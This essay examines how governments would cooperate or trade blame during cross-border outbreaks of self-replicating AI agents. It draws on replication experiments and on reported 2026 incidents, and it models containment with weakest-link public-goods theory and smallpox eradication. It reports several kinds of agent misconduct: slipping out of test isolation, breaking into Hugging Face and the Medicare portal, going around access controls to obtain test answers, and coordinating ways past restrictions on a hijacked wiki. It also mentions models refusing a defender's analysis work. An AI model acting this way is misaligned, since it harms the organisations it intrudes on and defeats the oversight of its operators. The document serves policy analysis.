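# International cooperation and blame after cross-border AI agent incidents

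## What is a cross-border AI agent outbreak, and what would states need from each other?

A cross-border AI agent outbreak is an event in which AI agents outside anyone's control copy themselves onto machines in several countries faster than people remove them. No such event is publicly known. It would be a fairly familiar computer security problem, since worms and networks of hijacked machines have crossed borders for decades. It would also be a diplomatic problem, because the copies would be in many countries at once and each government would have its own reasons for saying who was at fault. Governments could cooperate, accuse one another, or do both.

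An AI model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions on computers. The America First Policy Institute, a US advocacy think tank, lists running code, browsing the web and managing files as examples. A rogue agent is one that keeps acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, whether or not anyone intended this. A November 2024 post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the term slightly more narrowly, for replicating agents that no human or human organisation controls (Longterm Wiki keeps a partial copy of the post). On either definition, an agent that a criminal gang runs and can still switch off is not rogue. It is malicious software with a model inside, and it becomes rogue when the gang loses or gives up the ability to switch it off. A government that finds the agent on its hospitals' computers can't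 tell from those computers whether anyone can still switch it off.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 risk report, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), the application code around the model, and the software environment in which both run. Weights matter most because an agent that carries its own weights doesn't depend on a company's servers, so no company can stop it by closing an account. When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can obtain them and the developer can't recall them.

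### What a population of agents needs in order to last

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its test suite *RepliBench* around four things a replicating agent must do: obtain resources, get the model's weights out, install itself on computing power, and stay there for long periods. METR's 2024 post covered money and hardware, which its staff had first expected to hold agents back but no longer did. Agents that took 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which the scammer poses by email as a colleague or supplier, would earn hundreds of millions a year, and agents without legal standing could still buy retail hardware or sign contracts through shell companies. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable rogue agents would reach a dangerous scale, equivalent to more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

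METR had in mind agents that earn enough to cover their own costs. Models in 2025 were not close to doing so. In *RepliBench*, they could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that sellers run on customers and to set up copies that lasted. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described several of these skills as improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments.

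Most of the 2026 experiments follow a cheaper route, in which the agents take over the machines they run on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models tried to break into a server, install a working copy of a model there and start it. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs, and a larger sibling did so in 9 of 47. Those counts exclude runs in which the model refused, as the larger one did in most of its 124. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier, but the Claude models were installing the Qwen weights because they have no access to their own. In the run most relevant to borders, copies spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours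 and 41 minutes, from one starting prompt and without human intervention. The researchers had rented all four machines from cloud providers for the test, and each target had one easily exploited weakness and no defences.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a 2026 preprint, a Toronto-led group (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) released a worm built on an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 machines of mixed types, seeded with common real-world vulnerabilities. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 61.8% of the machines and reached up to seven generations. It ran its model on the stolen machines, so there was no account to close or central server to seize. It also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended. This weakens the usual remedy for a worm, which is to patch the fixed list of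 flaws it uses.

In a study dated 12 October 2026, Anthropic ran one model of 26 billion parameters across fifteen Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). In a separate test on eight emulated devices, the stronger open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four out of five runs. Its task was to spread a different model of 8 billion parameters rather than itself, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Anthropic calls the result an upper bound because it had made the devices trivial to enter. Models under 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps but struggled to string them together, and the company expects them to manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, as reported in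 The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic has not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* points out.

Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices (a botnet) made up mostly of such TV boxes, took in more than two million of them. The same study estimates, according to Centrum.cz, that a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined power of at most some 40 H100s. That is under half a percent of the scale METR's researchers were debating. So an outbreak could be very hard to end and still be weak, which would make it a chronic nuisance for states but unlikely to justify an emergency summit. This conclusion would not hold for an outbreak that got into data centres.

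*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is, and the review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it excludes the results above. The paper's more lasting point is that the best evidence may be out of reach, since no responsible researcher can release a self-replicating agent on the open internet to see what happens. The success rates from 2026 measure copying, but whether copies spread faster than they are removed also depends on defenders, including those in countries that may not try very hard.

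### Four origins that look alike

Investigators who examine an infected machine might find a model, some supporting code and a record of where the copy came from. The copy could have ended up there in at least four different ways.

The agent may have escaped from a developer. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has found four smaller cases of its own. In cases like these, one company holds most of the evidence. To look for further incidents, Anthropic ran a first scan over roughly 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million more closely. A foreign government could not repeat that search, so it would have to rely on the word of the company or the company's home government.

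Criminals may be running the agents for money. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an opinion newsletter relaying press coverage, describes an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about hackers who use an AI-driven tool to automate intrusions. The evidence in such cases lies in payments, rented servers and online accounts, often in several countries. Police forces have long experience asking each other for this kind of evidence.

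Or a state may be running the agents. In a branch of the *AI 2027* scenario, Ånestrand (2025) guessed that about a fifth of rogue agents would serve cyberwarfare, partly because they can hide their country of origin. Proof that a state was responsible would come largely from intelligence services, which don't like to reveal how they got it.

The last possibility is that unknown people built the agents on an open-weight model. Investigators could probably identify the model and therefore its publisher, but this would help them very little in finding out who released the agents, since anybody could have downloaded the model. Guan and colleagues note that a worm of this type needs no commercial AI platform, so a provider's refusals and usage limits have no effect on it. There may be no company with logs, and investigators may be unable to find the culprit.

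An outbreak can also combine these histories. In Ånestrand's scenario, China steals a model from an American company, both countries release copies to carry out cyber operations, and within weeks criminals are selling access to it. The model's builder, the states that released the agents and the people now profiting from them would all be different, so a government could truthfully identify one and leave the public to draw a false conclusion about the others. The scenario has about 100,000 rogue agents at large by November 2026, but nothing on that scale has come to light.

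### What each state would need from the others

States would first need warning from each other. The country where the copies start, or where the developer is based, may know of them days before anyone else, and the others need to learn which model is involved, how it gets into systems and how to recognise it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments have no common framework for analysing such events and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. A state that is unsure whether an incident qualifies can easily justify not telling others about it.

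States would also need evidence from abroad, such as a developer's logs, a copy of an infected server's disk, or the name of the person who rented the server. The formal way to get this evidence is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to gather evidence or act on its own territory.

Each state would then have to remove the copies at home, because generally only its own authorities can order its internet providers and data centres to act. Removal can work on ordinary consumer devices. When providers quarantined customers whose devices carried Mirai, an earlier botnet, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. However, Mirai could not rewrite its attack to suit each new machine, as an AI agent might. Any country that fails to remove its copies also leaves infected machines that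 put other countries at risk.

An agreed account of the cause would be the hardest need for governments to meet. It would help them decide whom to work with. If the agents escaped from a developer, the developer may know how to stop them. If a state is running them, it would be foolish to share details of the defence with that state. An agreed account would also keep each government from choosing the explanation that suits it.

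### Three senses of attribution

Attribution means finding and stating who is responsible, and people use the word for three separate things.

Technical attribution uses evidence to identify which model acted, from which machine and, when the evidence allows, who ran it. It can be incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, so for five days the public knew of a break-in without knowing whose agents had done it.

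Political attribution is a government's public accusation. It has no set standard of proof, and officials can suggest a cause without a technical finding. After a run of outages at American companies and the US aviation authority in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence. Mullin also said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The remark about superintelligence would have been much harder to take back if the contact had named a country.

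Conduct is legally attributed to a state when it counts in law as the state's own. Under the law of state responsibility, this happens when the state's organs carry it out, or when people act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Agents that nobody directs meet neither condition, and neither do agents that escape from a private company, even if foreign politicians call them American or Chinese. A state might still be responsible for its own failure to act, though not for the agents' conduct, under a duty of due diligence, which requires it to take feasible steps against harm that it knows is coming from its territory. The application of this duty to cyberspace is disputed.

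### Telling joint action from blame

Governments can easily issue statements of concern, so the test has to rest on conduct that outsiders can observe. Joint action means that a government does something another government needs against the outbreak, with that government's knowledge and at some sacrifice to itself. Blame means that a government either publicly says that another state ran the agents, released them, knowingly let them continue or must answer for the company that made them, or imposes a penalty on one of those grounds.

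| What states need | Conduct that counts as joint action | Conduct that counts as blame |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Passing on signs of infection before making them public | Announcing the outbreak with another state named as the culprit |
| Evidence | Handing over logs or disk copies on request | Publishing evidence to support a charge against a state, or accusing it of hiding some |
| Removal | Seizing servers at another state's request, or on an agreed date | Imposing sanctions on a state for harbouring the agents |
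| Account of the cause | Issuing a joint technical finding | Declaring another state responsible in law |

Some conduct is neither cooperation nor blame. A government that says copies are running on servers in a certain country has stated a technical fact, and one that names a criminal gang has accused only the gang. Either statement becomes blame if the government adds that the host state is protecting the copies or the gang. Disabling machines abroad without asking removes copies, but it isn't cooperation because no other state takes part. A government that clears other states of suspicion makes a political statement about cause without accusing anyone, as Washington did when it insisted that no foreign government had caused the November outages.

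States can cooperate on containment and blame each other during the same outbreak, because different people do the two jobs and need different information. Engineers who want to clean a server need its address and someone with the authority to switch it off, and they can get both from a country that their own government is publicly blaming. Cooperation is harder when both jobs need the same information. The logs that would help stop the agents may also show who let them out, so a government that expects to be accused has a reason to withhold the logs.

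## How did governments react when AI agents crossed borders in 2026?

Most of the logs from the 2026 incidents belonged to OpenAI, whose agents got into other organisations' systems during training and testing. None of those agents is reported to have copied itself from country to country, so the cases fall well short of an outbreak. But they give some evidence of whom governments accuse when someone else's AI enters computers on their territory. Australia's case is the best documented because a minister later released almost 100 pages of correspondence about it.

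### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in several communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty getting the figure, and one of the places it looked was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its access to some information, the model found a way in without an account. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in UTC, the date the prime minister gave.

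OpenAI later said that the model had run commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and written files there, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. This is consistent with Australian officials' statement that the portal holds only aggregate data and is separate from the systems that process individual claims. In its first email to the agency, on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed them among the things the model had retrieved. The Australians had been working from the first version, though the correction may simply reflect an ongoing investigation.

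OpenAI's agents also visited three other Australian bodies. A New South Wales crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool returned configuration data and logs. At Victoria's health department, the agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that material the department had meant to make public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents retrieved statistics that appear to have been public. On 24 September, four days before OpenAI published these details, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described all three interactions as "entirely normal".

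OpenAI and an activist site also disagree about what happened at the institute. OpenAI said that attempts to bypass access controls there had failed. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) describes an agent getting past the institute's anti-bot protection over more than 100 scans and taking the file from a server not meant for the public. The file was public, so the disagreement matters little here, but it would matter more if the two accounts came from governments that distrusted each other.

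OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed earlier training and testing runs after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. At 2:42 a.m. that day, it emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI attributed the 29-day gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

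The Australian side was slow as well. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post drawing on Guardian reporting. Marles said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the breach when they met earlier that month. The released messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to.

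Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He had already expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman, and he told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He announced a taskforce to review how the government handles AI incidents, a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate, and urgent legal advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The investigation would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to a wire report in the Cyprus Mail. Marles called the incident unacceptable and its impact "relatively minor".

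OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and again on 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before warning people, but had since learned that it was better to warn them with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed access to data at five or more Australian government websites and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government was considering a law that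 would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome one.

Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled the correspondence on 23 November after a senator asked for it. The government now expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. One proposal would make a company criminally liable for failing to prevent certain offences, according to the Vietnamese report *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* in Báo Mới. Lawmakers have not decided what standard of carelessness would apply, or how Australia would enforce the law against a company that operates across borders.

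### The other incidents

The July attack on Hugging Face was larger but less international, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. OpenAI had started about 1,200 agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to AND Magazine. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were trying to get the test's reference solutions. The investigators counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with about two and a half days of activity inside the company's own systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to such tests. OpenAI did not notice the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made it public.

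Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, asked leading American models to analyse data from it, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report. No government had to approve this because the model is open-weight.

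Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four cases on 30 July, and the tests behind them dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July. Reuters reported the fourth in September. Google's Gemini entered several systems by guessing login credentials, according to AFP in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, and Meta has also disclosed cases of its agents entering outside systems. AFP called Anthropic's first three victims unidentified and did not say who owned the systems that Gemini entered, so a foreign government that wanted to protest on behalf of its citizens would have had trouble knowing whether any were involved.

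In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed data on some US government websites (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that those incidents happened in the summer.

Transluce, an outside nonprofit research lab, found some of the remaining cases in the public logs of a service that opens web addresses in an isolated browser and records what happens. In a report on 23 September, it classed 6,467 of the logged scans as strong evidence of agent-like activity. The earliest confirmed instance was on 6 March at the data service of Thailand's narcotics control board, where an agent's first request failed and it tried several workarounds until it got a result. Elsewhere, agents probed websites for weaknesses after a request for a public statistic failed, but none of the break-in attempts Transluce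 identified seems to have worked.

A different group of agents took over a German programmers' wiki between May and June and used it as a message board, posting more than 10,000 messages about test answers and ways around their restrictions. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, publicised the case on 17 September, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

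| Incident | Who was harmed, and where | Who disclosed it, and after how long | Whom governments blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Services Australia | OpenAI told the agency after 84 days; the prime minister told the public after 98 | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | A US company | Hugging Face after 3 days; OpenAI admitted its part after 8 | OpenAI, in a lawsuit by California |
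| Anthropic's tests, from April | Unidentified organisations | Anthropic, on 30 July | No accusation known |
| Google and Meta models | Outside systems, owners not public | The companies; delays not public | No accusation known |
| US government websites, summer | US agencies | OpenAI, in late September | No accusation known |
| Thai narcotics board, 6 March | No damage known | Transluce, after 201 days | No accusation known |
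| German wiki, May to June | The site's users | Public by mid-September | OpenAI, by China's security ministry |

In the Hugging Face case, which was the quickest, the victim noticed the intrusion itself. In the Medicare case, the Australians depended entirely on OpenAI and waited twelve weeks.

### Company or state?

No government in the table is known to have accused the United States of releasing the agents, sheltering them or being responsible for the company that made them. Albanese directed his complaint at Altman, although Australia had grounds to complain about the US government. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that American law has no general requirement to disclose every cyber security incident. Australia could therefore have complained that the US government had left its companies unsupervised, though it is disputed whether international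 law would support such a complaint. The two governments already had a related quarrel, because the US government had criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16.

Canberra showed restraint partly because the damage was small and the party responsible had admitted it. Australia also wants American AI investment, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. This makes it hard to tell how much Canberra was influenced by the principle that companies answer for their own accidents. I would guess not very much, but this is only one case.

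American authorities acted against companies too. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that poor testing and safeguards had created a public nuisance. The complaint counts at least 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had made 27 public. Not all 80 were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The complaint also cites the Australian websites, so a US state is now citing harm to a foreign government in a case against an American company. OpenAI replied that every large developer faces these risks and that the suit singles it out for a problem across the industry, according to Inc. Russia. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, is running an industry-wide investigation, which an official confirmed to Reuters in September. Axios reported that it had started before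 OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

China is a harder test of the pattern because Beijing had something to gain from embarrassing Washington. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, some Chinese outlets presented the Hugging Face attack as dangerous American AI losing control and contrasted it with the helpful Chinese model, while others focused on how Chinese organisations should protect themselves. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), a commentary in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, referred to "American OpenAI technology" but treated the incident as a gap in AI security governance. The security ministry's article on the German wiki identified the agents as OpenAI's and warned that safeguards were falling behind the technology. In the parts that Global Times quoted, the ministry did not accuse the US government.

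The sharpest official Chinese remark was aimed at American chief executives who had warned about AI risk. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they were spreading "fear, confrontation and unfair competition", as a Portuguese-language report, *China* (2026), translated him. He added that China was ready to work with other countries on cyber security. The same day President Trump also rebuked the executives, saying their warnings would benefit China. Beijing had another reason for caution, because Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the end of the month. Its restraint towards Washington is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if no summit were coming up, or if computers in China were infected.

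Governments took little joint action either. On the day of Albanese's announcement, the leading AI companies warned the UN Security Council about the dangers and urged governments to work together. That week Albanese and other leaders signed a statement calling for better safeguards, but a shared statement is not joint action by the earlier test. No major agreement on AI governance or international standards followed, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026), a law firm's review of the month.

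### Why a large outbreak could go differently

In the Medicare case, OpenAI did most of what states would need from each other in an outbreak. It gave the warning, offered evidence, explained the cause and could stop the agents itself. This is probably the main reason Australia didn't need to ask Washington for help or blame it. If agents spread from an open-weight model that an unknown person had released, no company would send a warning. The criminals described in the FBI's November alert, who use an open-source attack tool called Artex, don't warn their victims either. In such cases, governments would have to rely on one another for warnings, evidence, explanations and help stopping the agents, and they would start asking which government had failed to provide them.

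Governments would not have time for the same delays if an agent were copying itself across borders. The copies in Air and colleagues' test crossed borders within hours, whereas Services Australia took a day and a half to open the email. When nobody knows what is going on, officials can't wait for the company to finish its review before they speak, and their first account may be as wrong as Marles's was about the three other websites. His mistake did little harm in Australia, but a government that had publicly blamed another state on equally thin evidence would find the mistake much harder to correct.

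The known cases are also a biased sample, because most are accidents that the company or the victim chose to disclose or that left traces in public logs. Homeland Security Newswire argues that a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory might stay hidden. Chinese laboratories' technical papers from 2026 describe agents that cheat and try to break out of contained tests, much as OpenAI's did. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. If foreign investigators found such an accident before it became public, the Chinese government would look as though it had concealed it, even if the laboratory had reported it properly.

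The American security firm CrowdStrike reported that attackers had targeted South Korean financial institutions with Chinese-developed AI tools for testing network defences. On 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning dismissed the report and objected to disinformation spread for political purposes, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*. The ministry treated the accusation as political even though it came from a private firm and concerned where the tools were made. In the same reply, Mao called for more cooperation and new international rules.

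## Could one uncooperative country keep an outbreak alive?

A single country that left its copies running could keep an outbreak alive indefinitely, though the outbreak might stay small elsewhere, depending on how many copies got out and how fast other countries removed them. Economists who study disease control have worked on much the same problem. They start from the idea that countries' efforts combine differently for different tasks.

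### Three ways of adding up effort

Ending an outbreak would be a public good, because everyone would benefit, including people who did nothing towards it, and one country's benefit would not reduce another's. Public goods usually suffer from free riding, in which each party leaves the work to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that free riding is worse for some public goods than for others, depending on how separate contributions combine.

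Countries' contributions to a shared good often add up, as cuts in greenhouse gases do. For some goods, only the smallest contribution counts. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells Hirshleifer's example of an island whose inhabitants build dykes against the sea, where the lowest dyke sets everyone's protection. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and one success is enough. He found that people fall less far short of the ideal amount with weakest-link goods than with goods that add up, and further short with best-shot goods.

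The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer security. In the weakest-link case, each of two parties matches the other's effort up to a personal limit, beyond which more effort isn't worth it to that party. Any equal level of effort between zero and the lower limit is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its effort alone. So the less motivated party's limit is the most effort either will make, and both can get stuck well below it. Reliability falls as more parties join, if effort is more burdensome for some than for others, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds it very burdensome. This is discouraging for containing an outbreak that could reach almost any country with an internet connection.

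### How smallpox held on

*Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, has a chapter on weakest links. Its clearest example is the eradication of a disease, which fails if one country fails. A disease spreads only if each case produces more than one further case on average. If a case would produce R₀ others in a population with no immunity, vaccinating a share of 1 − 1/R₀ stops the spread. R₀ is about 6 for polio, so the share is about 83%. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) explains that eradication succeeds only if the country with the lowest vaccination rate gets past that threshold. Botswana, for example, got rid of smallpox and then caught it again from South Africa.

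Smallpox persisted longest in Somalia. Its people were highly mobile, many resisted vaccination, and cases kept arriving from Kenya and Ethiopia, according to *The last smallpox outbreaks in the world*. The CDC, the US public health agency, reported in 1978 that Kenya had five cases after an importation from Somalia. Health workers found the last endemic case in the Somali town of Merca on 31 October 1977. The patient had spent no more than 15 minutes with two infected people, and the teams tracing their contacts had missed him, according to *The world's last endemic case of smallpox* (Deria, Jezek and colleagues, 1980).

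A government that doesn't cooperate with others may still stop an outbreak within its own borders. China had no relations with the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1967 and gave it no official information. Visitors' reports suggested that China had no smallpox, and the government confirmed this in 1973, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. A secretive state might likewise clean up its own networks during an AI agent outbreak and tell nobody.

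### A simple model of a safe haven

The rates in this illustrative model are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose the agents in a country make new copies each day equal to a fraction r of their number, while defenders remove a fraction d. The population grows if r is larger than d. Assume r is 15% in every country. One country is a safe haven, where harmful activity continues because the state will not or cannot stop it, and defenders there remove only 10% of the agents a day. Defenders in every other country remove 35%.

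The number of copies in the haven then grows by 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days, so 100 copies become 10,000 in about three months. The number in the other countries shrinks by 20% a day, so without any contact with the haven, those countries could get rid of 500 copies in about four weeks.

Now suppose that the haven's population levels off at 10,000, because the agents have run out of poorly protected machines, and that each day these agents make copies abroad equal to 1% of their number. A hundred copies arrive in the other countries every day. The population there settles at the point where the daily net loss equals the arrivals:

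copies abroad = (0.01 × 10,000) / (0.35 − 0.15) = 500

Defenders in those countries would remove copies every day and still have about 500, in all of the countries put together. (While the haven is still growing, the number abroad lags a little, at about 4% of the haven's population instead of 5%.)

| What changes | Copies outside the haven | Copies in the haven |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 10,000 |
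| Other countries block 90% of copies leaving the haven | 50 | 10,000 |
| Other countries block 99% | 5 | 10,000 |
| Other countries remove 55% a day instead of 35% | 250 | 10,000 |
| The haven removes 20% a day instead of 10% | Falls towards zero | Gone within about six months |

Cutting the haven's connections helps other countries far more than stepping up cleanup at home, but it doesn't end the outbreak. If the number of copies in the haven is still growing at 5% a day, the number abroad returns to its earlier level about 47 days after a 90% cut. A cut would also be hard to enforce, since an agent could go through a rented server in a third country that kept its links open. It would also harm the haven's ordinary internet users. The outbreak ends only in the last row of the table, which requires the haven to remove copies at only a little more than half the rate that other countries manage.

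Nobody has measured these rates for AI agents, but removal figures for the Mirai botnet give a rough comparison. They work out at about 17% a day where providers quarantined infected customers and about 9% where customers received no notice. With these rates instead of 20%, there would be roughly 600 or 1,100 copies abroad, respectively.

A bigger worry than a steady 500 copies is that agents in a haven could improve, for instance if somebody gave them a newer open-weight model. If better agents copied themselves at 25% a day instead of 15%, the number outside the haven would double to 1,000. At 35%, outbreaks in other countries would last even without new copies from the haven. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) describes drug resistance as another weakest-link problem, because a resistant strain that develops in one country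 can spread to all the others.

### Which tasks need everyone?

Much of the work against an outbreak does not depend on the least willing country. One software maker can write a patch that everybody uses, and one researcher can find an off switch, as happened with the WannaCry worm in 2017. These are best-shot goods, meaning that the best single effort determines the result. Similarly, polio research done in the United States for American needs produced vaccines that the whole world now uses. Hirshleifer's result suggests that such goods are especially prone to free riding, but a country will often pay for one alone if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost, according to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter. A large economy under attack would probably benefit that much. The difficulty is more likely to be technical, since one patch may not stop an agent that adapts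 its attack, and there may be no off switch.

The protection from installing patches and cleaning machines seems to depend more on the total effort across countries. In the model, halving the number of copies in the haven halves the number abroad, and adding a second haven of the same size doubles it. Countries can again free ride, because each country's cleaning partly protects its neighbours and so reduces their need to clean. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) describes "weaker link" goods, which fall between these two cases because the lowest contributions matter most but the others still count. Containing an outbreak probably belongs with these, since a badly defended country does more damage than its size would suggest, but good defences elsewhere still reduce the number of copies.

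The pure weakest-link rule applies only if governments want to eliminate every copy. If they will accept a few hundred, they can manage one uncooperative country. A government that has promised its public to eliminate the agents can keep that promise only if every other government cooperates.

### Why states would match each other, and why they might not

Cooperation is easier to organise for weakest-link goods because a party that slacks off lowers the result for itself too, so it can't free ride on others' effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute one after another and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Varian showed that if one party moves first and the other can see what it did, the two reach the best of their possible equilibria.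 Countries that clean up early and let others check may therefore bring more countries with them. Cooperation is harder when parties can't see each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that many equilibria are then possible and that even the best one is inefficient.

Eradicating smallpox also let every country stop vaccinating, which saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, according to Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004). The last country with the disease therefore had a strong reason to eliminate it, as long as it was confident that the others would too. Barrett calls this a coordination game.

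Ending an AI agent outbreak would bring no such reward, because anyone who had kept the weights could start another, so countries would have to go on patching and monitoring after the last copy disappeared. Even for smallpox, fear that terrorists might release the virus led some countries to stockpile vaccine, which reduced the savings. Without the reward, an outbreak could turn into what Barrett calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which the world gains if the last country acts but that country does not gain enough to do so. As other countries clean up, the last one receives fewer copies from abroad, which can give it even less reason to act.

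Poverty is the most common reason for failure. India gained about as much from smallpox eradication as the United States did, and elimination cost it only about $17 million more than it was already spending, but its own earlier attempt had failed for lack of technical and managerial skill. A poor country may also have more urgent problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that famine in Ethiopia was a much bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox then circulating there. Similarly, a government with few security staff might reasonably protect its hospitals' power supply before dealing with infected television boxes that mainly attack foreigners.

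Rich countries could pay, but the smallpox campaign suggests that they would do so late and grudgingly. International donors gave $98 million and the endemic countries spent $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Millions Saved*. Barrett calculates that the United States would have got back about 50 times its money even if it had paid the whole international bill alone. Yet for the first seven years all the donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, and the WHO's members approved the initial budget by a margin of two votes. This reluctance to pay is the most worrying part of the precedent, because nobody opposed eradication and the return was so high. Barrett suspects that each donor hoped the others would pay, and that the benefits were spread too thinly within each country for anyone to lobby for them.

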